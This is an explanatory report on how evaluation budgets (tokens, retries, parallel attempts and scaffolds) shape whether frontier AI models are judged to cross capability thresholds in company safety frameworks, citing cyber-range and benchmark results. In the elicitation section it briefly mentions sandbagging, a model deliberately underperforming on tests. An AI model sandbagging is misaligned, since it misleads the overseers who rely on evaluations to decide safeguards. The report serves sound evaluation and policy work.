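# Evaluation budgets and the meaning of capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

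## What is a capability threshold, and what is an evaluation budget?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company names dangerous things its models might become able to do and the safeguards it will apply once they can. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write such policies at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published a framework by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

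A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for more protection or a halt. The company tests a model to find out whether it has reached that level. The result depends partly on the evaluation budget, which is the amount of computation, repeated tries and engineers' time that the testers use.

### How a framework works

Under a frontier AI safety framework, a company applies certain protections if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. Putting this into practice takes four steps.

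The company first names a dangerous capability. It starts from a threat model, which is a plausible path from something a model can do to a catastrophe, and works back to the ability that the path depends on. METR found that the most common threat models were cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and help with biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all three and includes chemical weapons alongside biological ones.

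A company could tie its promises to something other than capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* compares the alternatives from the industry's point of view, since its publisher, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI developers. Training compute, the computation used to train a model, is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less of it. Risk, such as the probability of a given number of deaths, is closer to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for frontier AI. Capability is a compromise between the two, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies.

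The second step is to test the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers methods that differ a good deal in cost. Testers can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe enough. They can look for a bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, and check whether the model can make up for it. Or they can simulate a large part of an attack by having novices work through a mock sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and measuring how much the model raises the success rate.

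In the third step the company compares the results with the threshold, and in the fourth it applies safeguards or holds the model back. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its "High" level. At its "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development.

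That count included an older version of Anthropic's policy, and the newer one is looser on this point. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit the company to following the recommendations unilaterally. So the "then" half of the if-then is firmer in some policies than in others.

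OpenAI went through all four steps in public in 2026. In early August it tested Astra, an unreleased model, and concluded from the scores and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then tightened its security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model met the threshold. A developer can also hold a model back by releasing it to only a few people. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, as Critical in November, it gave access only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

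### Thresholds in words, tests in numbers

Companies write nearly all of these thresholds as descriptions. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity applies, among other cases, to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Anthropic's first biological and chemical threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Whether a model meets these thresholds depends mostly on how words like "many" and "significantly" are interpreted.

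Tests mostly produce numbers. In one common cyber test, the capture-the-flag exercise, the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the post behind that story, describes a "High" model as one that can build working remote attacks on well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions. That description contains no score, so somebody has to decide whether 76% on practice systems is evidence of the ability it describes.

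CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. These results from real software are much stronger evidence than practice scores, but a reader applying the threshold must still judge how flaws in two large pieces of software bear on the phrase "many critical systems".

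Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give detailed advance notice of which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it relies instead on developers making a strong argument for safety. xAI comes closer to a numerical rule. In the policy that METR examined, xAI's criterion for deployment is that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. This measures how often the model complies with dangerous requests, but not how much it could help if it did comply.

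A threshold written in words can directly describe the dangerous things someone could do with a model, while a benchmark score is only a proxy for them. It can also outlast several generations of tests, since a benchmark no longer separates new models once they all score near the top. But a person then has to judge how a test score relates to the written threshold, and the score itself depends on how the testers ran the model.

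### What a tester can spend

Developers pay for training compute before a model is ready for use. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation used to run the trained model, and whoever runs the model can choose how much to use for each task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws this distinction between improving the model itself and using more compute on a particular task.

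Language models read and write text in tokens, which are word fragments. For a given model, processing more tokens generally takes more computation, so people often use the token count as a rough measure of inference compute. A token budget is the most text that a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. When the budget runs out, the attempt ends, even if the model was still making progress.

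Early chat models answered almost immediately. Newer "reasoning" models first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Liu's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a lecture by the AI researcher Noam Brown, compares this with poker and Go programs, which became much stronger when they could search ahead before each move. Brown has since argued, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that performance increasingly depends on how much computation a model uses to work out its answer.

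Much of the rest depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and organises its calls. A model on its own can only return text, but a scaffold lets it run a command on a computer, read the output, keep notes and decide what to try next. The same model can therefore do very different things in different scaffolds.

Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a practice server. The tester can spend more on this one task in several ways:

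- Let the model reason for longer before it acts.
- Let it work for longer with its tools, so that it can scan the server, test an idea, read the error message and carry on for hours instead of minutes.
- Allow further attempts in sequence, each starting with a record of what failed before.
- Start many attempts in parallel, each with its own copy of the server, and keep whichever one works.
- Pay engineers to improve the scaffold, for example by adding a better debugging tool or a second model that checks the first one's plans.

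The first three are serial, so each step can build on the one before, but the work takes calendar time. Parallel attempts can finish in the time of a single attempt if there are enough computers, but they normally can't build on each other's results unless the scaffold shares them. Unlike both, staff time does not appear in the token count, and a scaffold that took a month to build can improve every later run.

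Parallel attempts help because a model's output is partly random, so the same instructions can fail on one run and succeed on the next. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%.

The formula overestimates the chance of success in many real cases. If the model lacks knowledge that the task needs, all 500 attempts may fail for the same reason. Somebody must also be able to recognise a success. That is easy with a break-in, where the attacker either gets access or doesn't, and much harder with a laboratory protocol that nobody has tried.

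Where no such check exists, a tester can take the most common answer. In an older example from Stanford lecture slides (2026), this kind of voting raised the score of Minerva, a language model, on a set of mathematics problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains levelled off before 100 samples. Extra spending can therefore stop raising scores, and the point at which it does depends on the task and on how the budget is spent.

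Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples), scaffolds and repeated attempts. It matters because a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, refused the request, or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check for refusals and sandbagging. The elicitation budget is the inference compute, number of attempts, staff time and calendar time that go into this work. An evaluation budget is the elicitation budget of the people running the test.

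### Whose budget?

Every evaluation team sets a token limit, a number of attempts and a deadline, and it could have chosen more generous limits. No comparable rule limits a determined user. People call inference budgets "unbounded" in this sense, even though money and computers are limited. How much a user can spend depends on the user's means and motivation, which the evaluator does not control.

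Three different budgets are easy to confuse. The evaluator's budget determines what the test can reveal. It has to cover many tasks, and often several areas of risk, before a release.

The product limit is whatever limit the company builds into the service it sells, such as a maximum answer length or a cap on an account's daily use. It can be lower or higher than the evaluator's limit, since the two serve different purposes. It restricts a single account or session more than it restricts a person, who can divide a job among several accounts and combine the results with their own scaffold. Somebody who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on other computers with no product limit. Anthropic recommends that developers argue that their models are safe against both misuse of their products and theft of the weights.

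The attacker's budget is the resources available to a person or group who wants to cause harm, and a state has far more than a lone amateur. A few frameworks give some idea of its size. For its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Magic, a company that builds coding models, describes in one of its cyber thresholds an attacker with three months, $1 million in compute and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate.

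Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt at a hacking task costs $100. An evaluator who gives a model ten attempts at each of 200 tasks spends $200,000, which is a serious test by most standards. Magic's attacker could spend $1 million, but more importantly, needs only one target. Spending it all there would buy 10,000 attempts, compared with the evaluator's ten per task.

For thresholds on automated AI research, the heaviest user of compute may be the developer rather than an attacker. The developer may run its own models around the clock on its own computers, with no product usage limits and a strong commercial reason to keep going.

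## Why is a capability threshold incomplete without a budget?

Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, has made the fullest case that capability thresholds are incomplete without a budget. He made it in a June 2026 essay and in a talk of the same name at ICML, a machine-learning conference. His criticism covers OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework.

Brown argues that a single benchmark score hides trends that matter for safety, because performance rises with compute through longer chains of thought, better scaffolds and teams of models working together. He claims that performance plateaus only at very large budgets, and that a state could spend more than $10 million on one task. He proposes that evaluators report performance as a curve against compute, and that companies update their frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

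The argument has four steps:

1. A capability threshold describes something that a model can do.
2. Whether the model does it in a test depends on how much the tester spends.
3. Success rates are still rising at the budgets that testers use, and some attackers can spend far more.
4. So a company can test a model, watch it fail, and still not know whether it has crossed the threshold.

Few people would dispute the first two steps, but the third is an empirical claim that can hold for some kinds of task and not others. METR (2026), in a note on measures of ability, treats a model's score as a function of spending. If the curve reliably flattens at a fairly low level of spending, METR considers the score at a fixed budget good enough for most purposes. If the curve never flattens, there is no well-defined plateau score to report.

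The evidence on plateaus is mixed and has changed over time. MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it covered. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also found that extra budget rarely changed results until recently. But in cyber tests since November 2025, AISI has seen recent models make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical evaluations allow.

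McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a flat curve can mean either that more compute doesn't help or that the model had no good way to use it in the test. For example, a tester who allows longer answers but no tools may find a plateau that disappears once the model can run code.

Brown's claim that performance plateaus only at very large budgets is stronger than his conclusion requires. His conclusion holds if performance is still rising somewhere between what the tester spent and what a relevant attacker could spend. His employer also has a commercial reason to favor the idea that more inference improves ability, since it charges more for the versions of its models that use more inference. AISI's results are therefore better evidence, though they cover cyber tasks much more thoroughly than biology.

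### Where the argument came from

An early version of the argument was about fair scoring and didn't mention danger. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers could climb a leaderboard just by spending more. One of their examples was AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. They wrote that there was seemingly no limit to the amount of inference compute that could increase accuracy.

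They then tried some cheap methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One was to call the same model again whenever its answer failed the sample tests, with slightly more randomness each time and at most five tries. This was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents they tested, one of which cost over 50 times as much. They concluded that evaluators must control for cost, and they described retrying as a scientifically meaningless way to raise accuracy.

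That view makes sense for a leaderboard, whose purpose is to find out who has had a good idea. It doesn't carry over to dangerous capabilities, because an attacker who gets into a hospital's network on the 900th try still has access to it.

By early 2025 the discussion had moved to governance. The AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd wrote about the implications of inference scaling in January, and Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, published the Forethought essay in February. Ord questioned training-compute thresholds such as the one in the EU AI Act, which applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. He suggested that a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of that amount, might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it were given 10,000 times the usual inference compute.

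He also noted that many techniques of the time hit plateaus that took substantial research to get past, so somebody who simply multiplied a model's compute by 100,000 might waste most of it. MIRI later concluded that inference scaling had not completely broken training-compute thresholds. It estimated that a developer who trains with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference to compensate.

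Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later report for the research organisation GovAI, that high running costs are a serious obstacle to deploying a stolen model at scale. They are much less of an obstacle for somebody who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a chemical weapon. For that person, inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough for those tasks.

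In 2026 several writers argued that capability thresholds share these problems, even though the company tests directly for the dangerous ability instead of guessing at it from training compute. Brown gave a first version of his talk, *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026), at a workshop in April. In May, Cerruti argued in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that a model that seems safe under limited testing may be unsafe once adversaries apply larger budgets and adapt their methods. Brown's essay followed in June. In the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he discussed the same problem in the score tables that companies publish with each new model, which don't account for how long the model may think.

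### Three readings of "the model can do X"

Suppose that a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can break into well-defended servers without human help. The word "can" is open to at least three readings:

- **Some budget:** there is an amount of spending, however large, at which the model succeeds.
- **The tester's budget:** the model succeeds within whatever limits the evaluation team used.
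- **A named actor's budget:** the model succeeds within the means of a particular kind of attacker, such as a criminal group with $1 million.

If "can" means "can at some budget", nearly every language model can do nearly everything. A language model gives some probability to each possible next token, so it normally has some chance, however tiny, of writing any given text, including a working attack. As Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues point out in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), such a model would solve every problem if it could make unlimited attempts. (Bradley Brown and Noam Brown are different researchers. The title refers to the monkey that types at random for ever and eventually produces any text you like.)

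A company that applied this reading would have to put its strictest safeguards on models that nobody considers dangerous. It could also never show that a model was below the threshold, because whenever the model failed a test, a critic could ask for a larger budget.

Reading "can" as "can at the tester's budget" makes the threshold measurable, but it also lets the company change the result by changing the budget. If the company halves the number of attempts, the same model will appear less capable and may need fewer safeguards. Two companies could also test identical models at different budgets and reach opposite conclusions about whether the threshold was met, without either making a mistake.

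Testers also choose their limits for reasons unrelated to attackers. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developers of SWE-Agent, a coding agent, capped each run at $4. METR reports that in one case AISI capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens because the models otherwise succeeded too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. That is a good reason to limit a measurement, but the limit doesn't show how much a criminal group would spend.

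Testers can keep their choice of budget from mattering much by raising the limit until the score stops improving. METR reports that it gave models enough tokens to reach a plateau in its time-horizon study. But if the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the result depends heavily on the budget the tester chose.

A threshold fits a threat model when it names an actor. A company worries about a capability because somebody with a certain amount of money, time and skill might use it. The same model can be past the threshold for a state and short of it for a lone amateur. Anthropic and Magic already write parts of some thresholds this way, describing a well-funded team and an attacker with $1 million in compute.

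Most other thresholds leave out more than the amount of money spent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises industry thresholds for often not making clear whether the model's user is a novice or an expert. An expert can notice that an agent is stuck and redirect it, which may help more than a tenfold increase in tokens.

Ord raised a difficulty with including inference in a threshold. Existing compute thresholds identify dangerous objects, but a threshold that also counted inference would depend on how people use the object. This is a problem for a rule that adds up the compute each user consumes. It is much less of a problem for a rule about what a model could do with $1 million of inference, because that is a fact about the model even if nobody spends the money. Similarly, a door's fire rating is a property of the door even though it depends on a stated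 temperature.

### A one-in-a-thousand chance at $10 a try

Some arithmetic shows how far the readings can come apart. Suppose that one attempt at a break-in costs $10 and succeeds with probability 0.001. The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, then gives these chances of at least one success:

- $100 buys 10 attempts and about a 1% chance of success.
- $10,000 buys 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance.
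- $30,000 buys 3,000 attempts and a 95% chance.

A tester who spent $100 on this task would have a 99% chance of seeing only failures. With $1,000, the chance would still be about 90%. Yet $30,000 is a small sum for a criminal group that expects a large ransom, and a trivial one for a state.

According to METR's formula, the expected cost of one success under independent retries is the cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. In this example, that is $10,000. This figure is often more useful than the 0.1% success rate because a reader can compare it directly with what an attacker can spend and hopes to gain.

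### When the arithmetic fails

The example assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, that the chance of success is above zero, and that the attacker can easily recognise a success. *Large Language Monkeys* is useful on all three assumptions, because Bradley Brown and his colleagues generated up to 10,000 independent answers per problem and measured coverage, the fraction of problems with at least one correct answer.

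Their results show how wrong the formula can be when applied to an average success rate. Gemma-2B, a small language model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each. If the model had a 0.02% chance of solving each problem per attempt, 10,000 attempts at each would solve about 86% of them, but the actual figure was 7.1%. The attempts were independent, so the gap probably arose because the problems differed, with the model having a reasonable chance of solving a few and almost no chance of solving the rest.

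So an evaluator who finds a 0.1% success rate across a whole benchmark can't conclude that $30,000 buys a 95% chance of success against a particular target. It may buy near certainty against some targets and almost no chance against others. Still, coverage in this experiment grew more than 300-fold, which can benefit an attacker who doesn't mind which target they succeed against.

If attempts aren't independent, the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. An attacker can test an exploit thousands of times on a private copy of some software, but the defenders of a live network may notice the first few failures and block the rest. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts, however, may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Bradley Brown and colleagues kept every attempt isolated, and they suggest that models would do better with feedback and access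 to earlier attempts.

The condition that *p* is above zero matters most for weak models. Eight Pythia models failed to solve any of the same programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The researchers suspect that Pythia was trained on too little code. 10,000 failures can't distinguish a probability of zero from one in a million. But at $10 an attempt, a one-in-a-million chance means an expected cost of $10 million per success, which almost no one except a state could afford.

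Recognising success is probably the condition that fails most often outside computing. On a set of mathematics problems, the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had coverage of 82.9% with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000. But someone without the answer key has to choose one answer from all those attempts. The researchers tried taking the most common answer and using a reward model, a second model that scores each answer. Neither method picked out many of the extra correct answers. Over the same hundredfold increase in attempts, the best improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

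Voting will rarely work in the $10 example, because a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts is very unlikely to be the most common one. The attacker has to test the candidates instead, which adds to the cost. If each candidate were a laboratory protocol that cost $1,000 to try, 3,000 attempts would cost about $3 million instead of $30,000.

The case for specifying a budget is stronger for cyber thresholds than for biological ones, because a successful break-in is obvious. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, estimates that an adversary with about $36 of compute could improve an agent's success rate on a set of practice hacking exercises by over 40%. By contrast, The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that every model AISI tested on HealthBench,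 a medical benchmark, plateaued within the standard budget. HealthBench doesn't measure help with weapons, so this is only weak evidence that budgets matter less for biological thresholds.

### Doesn't every test have arbitrary settings?

A sceptic could object that the budget is just one of many settings that testers have to choose, along with the prompt wording, tools and scoring rule, and that these choices don't make a test meaningless. *We need a science of evals* describes how Microsoft used a new prompting technique to take the top score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, days after Google's Gemini Ultra had set the record. The post uses such examples to show how hard it is to make confident claims about a model's maximum ability.

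The scale for measuring capability is also open to doubt. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. If neither axis of the capability curve is reliable, insisting on a stated budget may seem fussy.

Lewis's problem is serious for claims such as "this model was a big leap", but a threshold depends only on whether an actor can get a certain thing done, which doesn't require an equal-interval scale. The point about prompts is mostly right. The time engineers spend on prompts and scaffolds is also part of the elicitation budget, and a threshold that specified only a number of tokens would leave it out.

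Budgets differ from many other test settings because the gap between tester and attacker can be enormous and the direction of its effect is often predictable. A state that spends 100,000 times as much as the tester on one target will almost certainly do at least as well, whereas a different examiner could make a driving test easier or harder.

Whether this changes a decision depends on the model. Suppose a company reads its threshold as a better-than-even chance of breaking into a given server, and each attempt again costs $10. For three imaginary models, the chance of at least one success is:

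| Chance per attempt | With $100 | With $10,000 | With $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 89% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | about 10% |

The budget does not change the verdict for the first model, which passes the threshold even in a cheap test, or for the last, which falls short even with Brown's $10 million. For the middle model, the verdict depends on whose budget the company has in mind. Under the same assumptions, any model with a per-attempt chance of success between about 7 in 10 million and 7 in 100 would pass the threshold at $10 million but not at $100.

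That range is wide, but the objection is correct that many real decisions fall outside it. The budget also makes no difference if a company has already applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, as OpenAI did in part when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The decision most at risk is to release a model with ordinary safeguards because it failed its capability tests.

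### "Undefined" or "underspecified"?

A capability threshold without a budget is incomplete, but "undefined", the word some critics would use, is too strong. It implies that there is no fact about whether any model has crossed such a threshold. The word is accurate only for the plateau score of a curve that has no plateau.

Often it is clear whether a model has crossed a threshold even when no budget is stated. If a model breaks into hardened systems in a company's own tests, any attacker with the same access, skill and money could probably get it to do the same. The company doesn't need a stated budget to know that it should act, although if the test cost millions, the result leaves open whether an amateur could repeat it. And a model that makes no progress with $10 million of well-used compute is below the threshold for almost any attacker worth considering.

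A capability threshold without a budget is better described as underspecified than incomplete, because its meaning is clear once someone specifies the actor and the budget. For many models, every plausible choice of the two gives the same answer. The choice of budget matters when a model fails at the tester's budget but its success rate is still rising as the budget grows. The threshold's wording then doesn't determine whether the model has crossed it, so whoever chooses the budget is in effect deciding whether the safeguards apply.

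## How much does measured capability rise with the budget?

The gain from a larger budget depends heavily on the task. On short hacking exercises, all ten models in one set of AISI tests were still solving more tasks when their budget ran out at 50 million tokens. On a set of hard medical questions, models gained almost nothing from several hundred times the usual budget. In both cases the testers allowed far more tokens than evaluators normally do, and tracked how much each model had solved throughout the run.

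### Hacking exercises and simulated networks

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests run by AISI and Irregular, an AI security company. Each organisation tested models released by the end of November 2025 on a subset of its own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so attempts this long need compaction, which means replacing the older part of the record with a summary.

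Both older and newer models solved more tasks with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have thought the models couldn't solve those tasks.

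AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a threshold. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so the success rate rises by an average of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, each further gain of 5.4 points would require twice as many tokens, and the model would need about 650 million to succeed half the time.

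The samples were large enough to show that success rises with the budget, but AISI considers them too small to give precise success rates. AISI also couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

Short exercises mostly test one skill at a time. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied longer attacks in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, using simulated networks called cyber ranges and budgets from 10 million to 100 million tokens. In one range, The Last Ones, the model has to get into a corporate network and steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another.

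*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* includes results from this range for five models released between September 2025 and April 2026, with five runs each. Three of the models were still making progress at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, one far below the other. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, probably lacked the skills to get further, while Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model and the newest, had already completed most of the range. A plateau is reassuring only when it reflects a lack of skill.

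AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the full attack, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete the attack with a larger budget. The test used only one network and five runs per model, so the exact position of each curve is quite uncertain.

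### Five benchmarks outside cybersecurity

McFadyen and colleagues designed their main experiment to find out whether the pattern holds for other kinds of work. They tested three generations of models from each of two companies: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The oldest came out in May 2025 and the newest in March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks:

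- **FrontierMath:** expert-level mathematics problems, which the model can work on by writing and running code.
- **Humanity's Last Exam:** very hard questions from many academic fields, with no tools. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions, because a model that may answer repeatedly could simply guess its way through the options.
- **TerminalBench:** jobs that the model has to do by typing commands on a computer.
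- **SWE-Bench Pro:** changes to real software projects.
- **HealthBench:** medical conversations, in which a second model marks the reply against criteria written by physicians. The researchers used the hard subset.

Together with The Last Ones and AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, this makes seven benchmarks. The researchers reused existing data for the two cyber ones.

In the main experiment, each model attempted each task ten times, five with "oracle" feedback and five without. With feedback, the model was told after every answer whether it was right (or, on HealthBench, its score), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Without feedback, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run stopped early if it kept submitting the same one.

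The researchers then worked out what budget published evaluations typically use for each benchmark, and measured how much scores rose between that budget and their own larger one. Where published budgets vary, they measured the gain from the largest. The table gives the average gain over the six models and both feedback conditions, with the spread across models after the ± sign. The last column gives the gain per doubling of the budget.

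| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.03 |

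TerminalBench's gain per doubling of the budget is close to the figure for FrontierMath. Its total in the gain column is small because the researchers raised the budget by only about a third above the largest typical one, and all six models were still improving when they hit the limit. Scores rise much more slowly with budget on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. On HealthBench, more than nine doublings beyond the typical budget raised the score by a third of a point.

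The FrontierMath result is the least reliable in the table. The researchers used only 12 problems, while the other benchmarks had between 86 and 100 tasks each. One FrontierMath problem is therefore worth about 8 points, and the average gain is fewer than one and a half problems. The newer models may also have seen some of the public problems in training.

All of these scores are generous because a run counts as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last answer from the runs without feedback, success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro but fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The scores are also conservative in one way, because the researchers deliberately kept the scaffold simple and did not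 tune it to each benchmark.

### Why two accounts of the software results differ

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post about the same line of research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. That makes software look much more responsive to the budget than the table above, which shows gains of 1.3 points and 0.3 points on these benchmarks.

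The two accounts are compatible because they start from different budgets. The table starts at 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, and most of the improvement comes below those budgets. The July post starts at 1 million tokens, so it includes that improvement.

Either starting point can be called typical, since published evaluations of the same benchmark use such different budgets. The public rankings for these two benchmarks don't limit tokens. TerminalBench sets time limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, depending on the task, and evaluators of SWE-Bench Pro cap turns at anywhere from 50 to 250. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* estimates that 50 turns come to about half a million tokens and 250 turns to 16 million. An evaluator who stops at 50 turns may miss a good deal of a model's capability, though very little is lost by stopping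 at 250.

METR has also found plateaus on software tasks. It allowed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most METR had ever used, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a more direct test with Opus 4.5. The model's performance in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, had not clearly leveled off at 8 million tokens. METR quadrupled the budget to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

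The scaffold sometimes affects measured capability more than the last few doublings of the budget do. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's standard scaffold, meaning it would complete software tasks of about that length half the time. METR's preliminary estimate in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its coding models, was below one hour, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. For Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, METR found no statistically significant difference between the companies' scaffolds and its own.

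### Longer tasks need more tokens

Differences in task length partly explain why measured capability was still rising at 50 million tokens in some evaluations but flat after 5 million in others. For its July post, AISI took 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. It compared the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each task with the time a skilled human would take.

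The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed ≈ *a* × (human time)^*b*

Here *a* is a constant, and AISI estimates that *b* is between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human twice as long needs about 1.6 times as many tokens if *b* is 0.7, and twice as many if *b* is 1.

AISI also gives round numbers: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human one minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the formula allows. With an exponent of at most 1, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but AISI's figures imply about 1,000 times as many. The figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend, and the data can include only tasks that some model has solved.

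Even so, the relationship helps to explain METR's plateau. If an hour of human work takes a few million tokens, a task at the 2-hour-42-minute horizon needs about 5 to 10 million, and the shorter tasks that the model solves more often need less. A larger budget helps such a model only if it can also stay on track through a longer task, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mostly couldn't. The Last Ones also fits the relationship, at 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work (30 million tokens for 20 hours).

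A plateau on METR's tasks is little evidence that a stronger model would plateau on longer tasks. METR runs each task six times and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. But according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. For the strongest models, the suite may not contain enough long tasks to show how much a very large budget would improve performance.

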